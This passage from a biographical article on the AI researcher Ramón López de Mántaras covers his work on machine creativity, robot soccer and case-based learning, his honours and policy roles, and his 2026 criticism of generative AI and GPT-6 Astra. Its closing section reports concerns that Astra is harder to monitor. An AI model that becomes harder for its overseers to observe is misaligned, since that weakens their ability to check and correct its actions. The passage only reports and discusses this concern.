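The philosopher John Searle argued that a program only manipulates symbols and attaches no meaning to them. López de Mántaras replies that a running program also causes things to happen in a machine, and that causal relations can explain how a thought is about something. He accepts that existing programs have too few such connections to the world, but thinks that future robots with advanced sensors may have enough. His reply depends on a causal theory of meaning, which he describes as generally accepted but many philosophers dispute.

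Another objection is that machines have no place in human society as creators. He regards this as a moral question, not a scientific one. He answers the objection that programs are not conscious of what they make by saying that evolution has produced new things without being conscious either.

His starting point is also open to doubt, because SaxEx took its expressive choices from a human player's recordings and a sceptic could credit the player with the creativity. Gerhard Widmer, Sebastian Flossmann and Grachten, who wrote a program that plays classical piano, avoided the question by saying that creativity is "in the eye of the beholder".

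López de Mántaras helped to establish computational creativity as a research field. With Simon Colton and Oliviero Stock, he edited a special issue of *AI Magazine* on the subject in 2009, and he served on the programme committee of the field's international conference from 2011 to 2016. His lecture for the Engelmore award in 2011 was about the music systems.

### Robot soccer: choosing a team play

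In robot soccer, a program has to choose a solution while opponents try to spoil it. Raquel Ros wrote her doctoral thesis on this problem under López de Mántaras, and the two worked on it with Arcos and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University. They used the Four-Legged League of RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, in which teams of four Sony AIBO robot dogs played without human control.

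Ros, Arcos and colleagues (2008), in *A Case-Based Approach for Action Selection and Coordination in Robot Soccer Gameplays*, define a case as a situation on the field plus a sequence of actions for each robot. One robot might fetch the ball and pass it while another waits, receives it and shoots. Each case also has a scope, which is how far the ball and opponents can be from their original positions with the play still making sense. Because the field is symmetrical, one case yields three more by reflection.

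The robots can move themselves into position, but they cannot choose where the ball and the opponents are. The program therefore treats the two kinds of position differently. It rates the similarity of the ball's position by

similarity = exp(−[(Δx/τx)² + (Δy/τy)²])

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the ball's position now and in the case, and τx and τy set the size of the scope. If τx is 450 mm, a ball that is 225 mm away along the field scores 0.78. At 450 mm it scores 0.37, and beyond that the program rejects the case. It also checks whether opponents block the ball's path and how well their positions fit the case. For its own robots, it adds up how far they would have to walk to reach their starting positions. In music, the program changed the old solution to fit the new problem, but here the robots partly change the situation to fit the old solution.

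Ros and colleagues compared this method with a reactive one, in which the robot with the ball tried to dodge opponents and its teammate kept out of the way. Two attackers played against a defender and a goalkeeper from four starting positions. The researchers ran 4,000 trials in simulation and 120 with real robots. In the table, a shot counts if it went in or passed no more than 25 cm outside a goalpost.

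| Starting position | Trials per method | Shots, CBR | Shots, reactive | Defender's touches per trial, CBR | Defender's touches per trial, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, simulated | 500 | 34% | 28% | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| 2, simulated | 500 | 34% | 31% | 1.38 | 2.13 |
| 3, simulated | 500 | 31% | 17% | 1.35 | 2.20 |
| 4, simulated | 500 | 44% | 26% | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 3, real | 30 | 30% | 17% | 1.40 | 2.27 |
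| 4, real | 30 | 23% | 37% | 0.60 | 1.07 |

Passing clearly kept the ball away from the defender. The results for shots with real robots are less certain, because 30 trials are too few to rule out chance in either direction. In position 4, the closest to the goal, the reactive robots did better. They could score with two kicks, while the CBR robots needed at least three, which gave the goalkeeper more time. Ros and colleagues concluded that a team should plan its passes across most of the field but shoot quickly near the goal, and they proposed combining the two methods.

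The real trials were also easier than a match. The robots could not reliably see their opponents, so the opposing robots reported their own positions. In the CBR trials, all the robots stopped for five seconds after each play to work out where they were. The final article, *A case-based approach for coordinated action selection in robot soccer* (Ros, Arcos and colleagues, 2009), added trials against two defenders, and the CBR team again did better overall.

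### Cases as hints for learning

The soccer robots could choose among plays in their case base, but they did not learn from the results which ones worked best. A program can learn this by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. It estimates the long-term reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s, and updates the estimate after each attempt. Learning this way can take a very large number of attempts, which is a serious problem for a real robot.

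López de Mántaras and the Brazilian researcher Reinaldo Bianchi used cases to shorten the search. They published the idea with Ros in 2009, and a version for several learning robots in 2010. A similar past case suggests an action, and the program gives that action a bonus H. It then usually picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ξH(s, a)

where ξ sets how much weight the hint gets. Suppose the program currently values dribbling at 0.4 and passing at 0.3, and a past case adds a weighted bonus of 0.2 to passing. The robot tries the pass, at 0.5 against 0.4. If passes keep failing and their estimated value drops to 0.1, the total falls to 0.3 and the robot goes back to dribbling. A good hint therefore saves time, while experience can still overrule a bad one. In 2011, with Luiz Celiberto and Jackson Matsuura, they extended the method to transfer learning, in which cases from one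 task speed up learning in another.

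## What honours and offices has he held, and what does he do and say now?

López de Mántaras has received honours for his research and for the years he spent running the field's journals, conferences and associations. He is now an emeritus professor and a public critic of generative AI.

### The main honours

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Fellow | ECCAI, the European AI association (now EurAI) | Exceptional distinction in AI in Europe |
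| 2011 | Robert S. Engelmore Memorial Lecture Award | AAAI, an AI association based in the United States | Applied AI research and service to the field |
| 2012 | National Computer Science Award | Spanish Computer Society | Work in computing |
| 2016 | Distinguished Service Award | EurAI | Service to AI in Europe |
| 2017 | Donald E. Walker Distinguished Service Award | IJCAI, which runs a leading international AI conference | Contributions and service to the field |
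| 2018 | Julio Rey Pastor national research prize | Spanish science ministry | Research in mathematics and information technology |
| 2026 | Honorary membership | Professional association of computer engineers of Galicia | Pioneering work in AI and an ethical view of technology |

EurAI's *How to apply to the Fellows program* currently limits fellows to 3% of the members of the national societies and usually requires candidates to have at least ten years of work after their doctorate. EurAI started the program in 1999, so López de Mántaras was among the early fellows.

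According to AAAI's *Robert S. Engelmore Memorial Lecture Award*, the association chose López de Mántaras for pioneering work in several fields of AI, above all case-based reasoning and pattern recognition. It also cited his applied work in design, diagnosis and music, and his international service. The award commemorates Engelmore, a former editor of *AI Magazine* who also worked on practical uses of AI. The winner lectures at AAAI's conference on applications, writes an article for the magazine and receives $1,000.

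The University of Western Sydney, where he holds an honorary post, describes him as the first winner who worked outside the United States. AAAI's list supports this, since the earlier winners all worked in the United States. The next winner who worked abroad was Raquel Urtasun of the University of Toronto, in 2024.

The 2016 and 2017 awards are mainly for organizing. EurAI asks nominators to concentrate on a candidate's service and give less detail about academic work (*How to apply to the Distinguished Service Awards*). He was the third person to receive the EurAI award. IJCAI had given the Walker award to 15 people since 1979 before it chose him. Six of the nine people who received the EurAI award up to 2024 also have the Walker award, so the two are not independent measures of esteem.

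López de Mántaras lists the 2012 and 2018 prizes on his page. EurAI's *Distinguished Service Award 2016* also lists the 2012 prize, and CiTIUS, a research centre for intelligent technologies at the University of Santiago de Compostela, lists the 2018 prize. He had served on the Julio Rey Pastor jury himself in 2001.

He also won the City of Barcelona research prize, in 1982 according to him and CiTIUS, or in 1981 according to EurAI. In November 2016 he became a member of the Institut d'Estudis Catalans, the Catalan academy of sciences and humanities.

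López de Mántaras received his most recent honour on 12 June 2026, at the Galician engineers' annual gala in Santiago. Their president, Fernando Suárez, praised his "ethical, humanistic and responsible vision of technology" as well as his research. López de Mántaras called the honour a recognition of everyone he had worked with.

### Offices and policy work

López de Mántaras was editor-in-chief of *AI Communications*, the journal of the European AI association, from 1992 to 1996. Before that, he had spent four years on the association's executive board. He helped found the Spanish AI association, was its vice-president from 1987 to 1993, and was president of its Catalan counterpart from 2002 to 2006.

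His most senior international office was at IJCAI, which confirms that he was a trustee from 2003 to 2013, president of the trustees from 2007 to 2009, and chair of the 2007 conference. He then chaired the committee for two of its research awards until 2013. He was also an associate editor of the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* from 2007 to 2014, so his first years as director of the IIIA coincided with some of his heaviest duties elsewhere.

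Governments began asking for his advice on AI policy in 2018. From September of that year until March 2019, he represented Spain's science ministry in the European Commission group that prepared the "AI Made in Europe" plan. In 2019 he coordinated the working group that wrote the Spanish strategy for AI research, development and innovation. The government followed it with a broader national AI strategy in December 2020. Also in 2019, he worked on the Catalan strategy, helped evaluate Germany's AI research centres, and advised the French research agency on choosing 40 AI professorships.

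### His present work and popular books

López de Mántaras is an emeritus research professor of the CSIC at the IIIA. CiTIUS reports that he now works on reasoning by analogy, which is closely related to case-based reasoning, and on causal and transfer learning. He has sat on CiTIUS's external scientific committee for more than ten years and now chairs it.

He also has honorary posts at two universities in Sydney. His own page lists him as an adjunct professor at the University of Western Sydney from September 2013 and at the University of Technology Sydney from January 2014, but CiTIUS calls him a distinguished visiting professor at both.

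His popular books are *Inteligencia artificial* (2017), written with Pedro Meseguer, and *100 coses que cal saber sobre intel·ligència artificial* ("100 things you need to ...", 2023). CiTIUS lists the 2017 book as "Que sabemos de", which is the name of the series it belongs to, but CCCB's *Ramón López de Mántaras* gives the correct title.

### Military research and the Barcelona Declaration

Above the list of publications on his page, López de Mántaras prohibits anyone from using his results for military purposes or against human rights. The notice has no date, but the page includes work from 2019. The notice is more a moral appeal than a legal barrier, because copyright protects the text of a paper but not the method in it, so anyone can program his distance measure for decision trees.

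In 2017 he helped draw up the Barcelona Declaration, a short code for developing and using AI in Europe. He published it in *AI Communications* in 2018 with the Belgian researcher Luc Steels. The declaration called for caution about what AI can do, tests of its reliability, limits on its autonomy, and the preservation of human expertise. It also said that people should be able to challenge a decision that affects them and get an explanation of it, and that they should know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.

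An expert system such as MILORD can meet the demand for explanations fairly easily by listing the rules that led to a diagnosis. A neural network's output is harder to explain because the network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, which people cannot simply read.

### The case for combining two kinds of AI

López de Mántaras and Brunet distinguish knowledge-based AI from data-based AI in *¿Qué es la inteligencia artificial?*. López de Mántaras has worked on both, the first with MILORD and the second with decision trees.

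He wants to combine them in what researchers call neurosymbolic AI. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, shows how this can work. A symbolic program applies strict rules to derive everything it can from the facts of a geometry problem. If this doesn't produce a proof, a neural network suggests an extra point or line, and the symbolic program tries again. The network supplies ideas that would be hard to write down as rules, and the rules ensure that each step of the proof is valid.

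López de Mántaras made this case in an interview with Computerworld about the Galician award. Forgenex's *Generative AI is an energy and cognitive dead end* (2026) adapts that interview, so its wording may differ from his. He argued that the AI of more than four years ago was "more cognitively interesting" and got extraordinary results at a much lower cost. He wanted generative AI combined with these older methods to solve specific problems, not to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). He blamed the large technology companies for refusing to change course.

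The older methods do use less electricity, but people had to write every one of RENOIR's rules. Much of the appeal of learning from data was that it avoided this work.

### Energy, lost skills and large companies

López de Mántaras called generative AI's energy use unsustainable, put it at "5 or 10%" of a large country's consumption, and added that it also uses water. The figure is plausible for electricity if it covers all data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres had used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Generative AI accounts for only part of that electricity, and for a still smaller share of the country's total energy use.

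He also fears that people will lose abilities they hand over to a chatbot. "Writing is thinking," he said, and he mentioned studies of the effect on students. One of the stronger is a randomized trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more exercises, but they did 17% worse than the others in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The trial supports his warning, but it also suggests that the design of the tool matters a great deal.

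His political proposals go further than those of the Barcelona Declaration. He wants governments to break up the largest technology companies, and says nobody should build lethal autonomous weapons or systems for mass surveillance or for manipulating information. He thinks companies have already violated all of these limits for profit, and he accused Anthropic, which presents itself as an ethical company, of "ethics washing". He also warned businesses that a price rise or a network failure could leave them unable to work if they rely on one supplier.

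López de Mántaras accused the European Union of giving in to lobbyists by delaying its AI law until 2027 and by not making companies publish their energy and water use. The delay applies to the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. He is right at least about energy use, which developers of general-purpose models must record for regulators but do not have to publish.

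### Is GPT-6 Astra general intelligence?

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 revived the argument about AGI. Reason Why's *La AGI ha llegado* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful and said that people might one day look back on roughly this moment as the start of the AGI era. According to the headline of Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI itself said that it had reached AGI.

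In *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model"*, a statement for Spain's Science Media Centre, López de Mántaras called such talk a marketing strategy to attract investors. The companies certainly have a motive. Nvidia sells the chips that the industry runs on, and Huang had announced AGI before, as Alcolea (2026) pointed out in *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra*. But a company can gain from a true claim, so the motive doesn't show that the claim is false.

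His objection about definitions is stronger. OpenAI has defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. López de Mántaras replied that a few outstanding test scores and demonstrations cannot show that a model meets such a broad definition. He added that Astra did worse than Claude 5.1 on some measures of software development, and worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on other tests. These comparisons show that Astra was not the best model at everything, but they are weak evidence of whether it meets OpenAI's definition, which compares AI with people.

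He also argued that some of Astra's most spectacular results depended on tools, memory and other components that are not part of a language model. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 support this claim. The test's game-like puzzles come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

Blanco (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that on 3 September the model scored 63% on the ARC Prize Foundation's test of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, and 99% with a special adapter. Even 63% was a great advance, since the best models had scored under 1% when the foundation launched the test in March 2026.

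López de Mántaras concluded that Astra is neurosymbolic and therefore not AGI. That does not follow, because whether a system is general depends on what it can do, however it is built. His argument is also hard to reconcile with his June interview, in which he recommended neurosymbolic AI and said that the large companies did not want it. If he is right about how Astra works, one of those companies has moved towards the approach he recommended. Blanco reports a narrower criticism from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who said that building symbolic models of a puzzle doesn't guarantee that a system will be reliable in the open world. That is a fair doubt, because a puzzle has fixed rules and a definite goal, which many real jobs lack.

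*¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?* (López de Mántaras, 2024), a set of slides from July 2024, divides AI into specific AI, which he equated with all current systems, and general AI, which he placed in the future with a question mark. One of his examples of specific AI was AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Models such as Astra fit this division badly because they do far more than one kind of task, whether or not they match a person at every one of them.

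### Form and meaning

López de Mántaras's most fundamental objection to Astra is that it works only on linguistic form (the structure and probabilities of its data) and has no real connection to meaning. He says people imagine a mind behind the words because the program imitates human language so well.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In their view, a program that learns only from text cannot learn meaning, because the text contains the words but not what speakers intend by them.

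An experiment with the board game Othello complicates this. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on written lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that internal board, the network's next moves changed to suit the new position. Learning from form alone had therefore produced a working model of what the moves described. But Othello is a small, closed world, and a critic can still deny that the network means anything by its moves.

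López de Mántaras earlier replied to John Searle that a robot's causal connections to the world could give its symbols meaning, which suggests a middle position. Astra is not a robot, but it can operate a computer by itself and respond to the effects of its actions. By his earlier standard, this should count as at least a small connection to the world, so "exclusively" form looks too strong.

Tests can show how well a model handles new problems, how often it fails, and how much help it needs. With enough evidence from real jobs, they could also show whether it meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. But they cannot determine whether meaning requires intentions, a body or consciousness, so someone who thinks it does can accept a perfect score and still deny that the model understands anything.

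### A model that is harder to monitor

López de Mántaras's concern about monitoring doesn't depend on that dispute, since a system can do damage whether or not it understands what it is doing. He said that the more a system can do on its own, the harder it can be to find out what it is doing, and that OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor. He added that Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and the UK's AI Security Institute regard this as a dangerous step backwards.

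Press reports at the launch raised the same problem. Marquez (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra llega como el gran salto de OpenAI*, wrote that Astra could do much more for its users but would be harder to supervise. Arrilucea (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra dispara las alarmas por ser una IA más potente*, warned that its lack of transparency could destabilize how companies and states are run. This is the best-supported part of López de Mántaras's criticism of Astra, because OpenAI had no commercial reason to admit the weakness.
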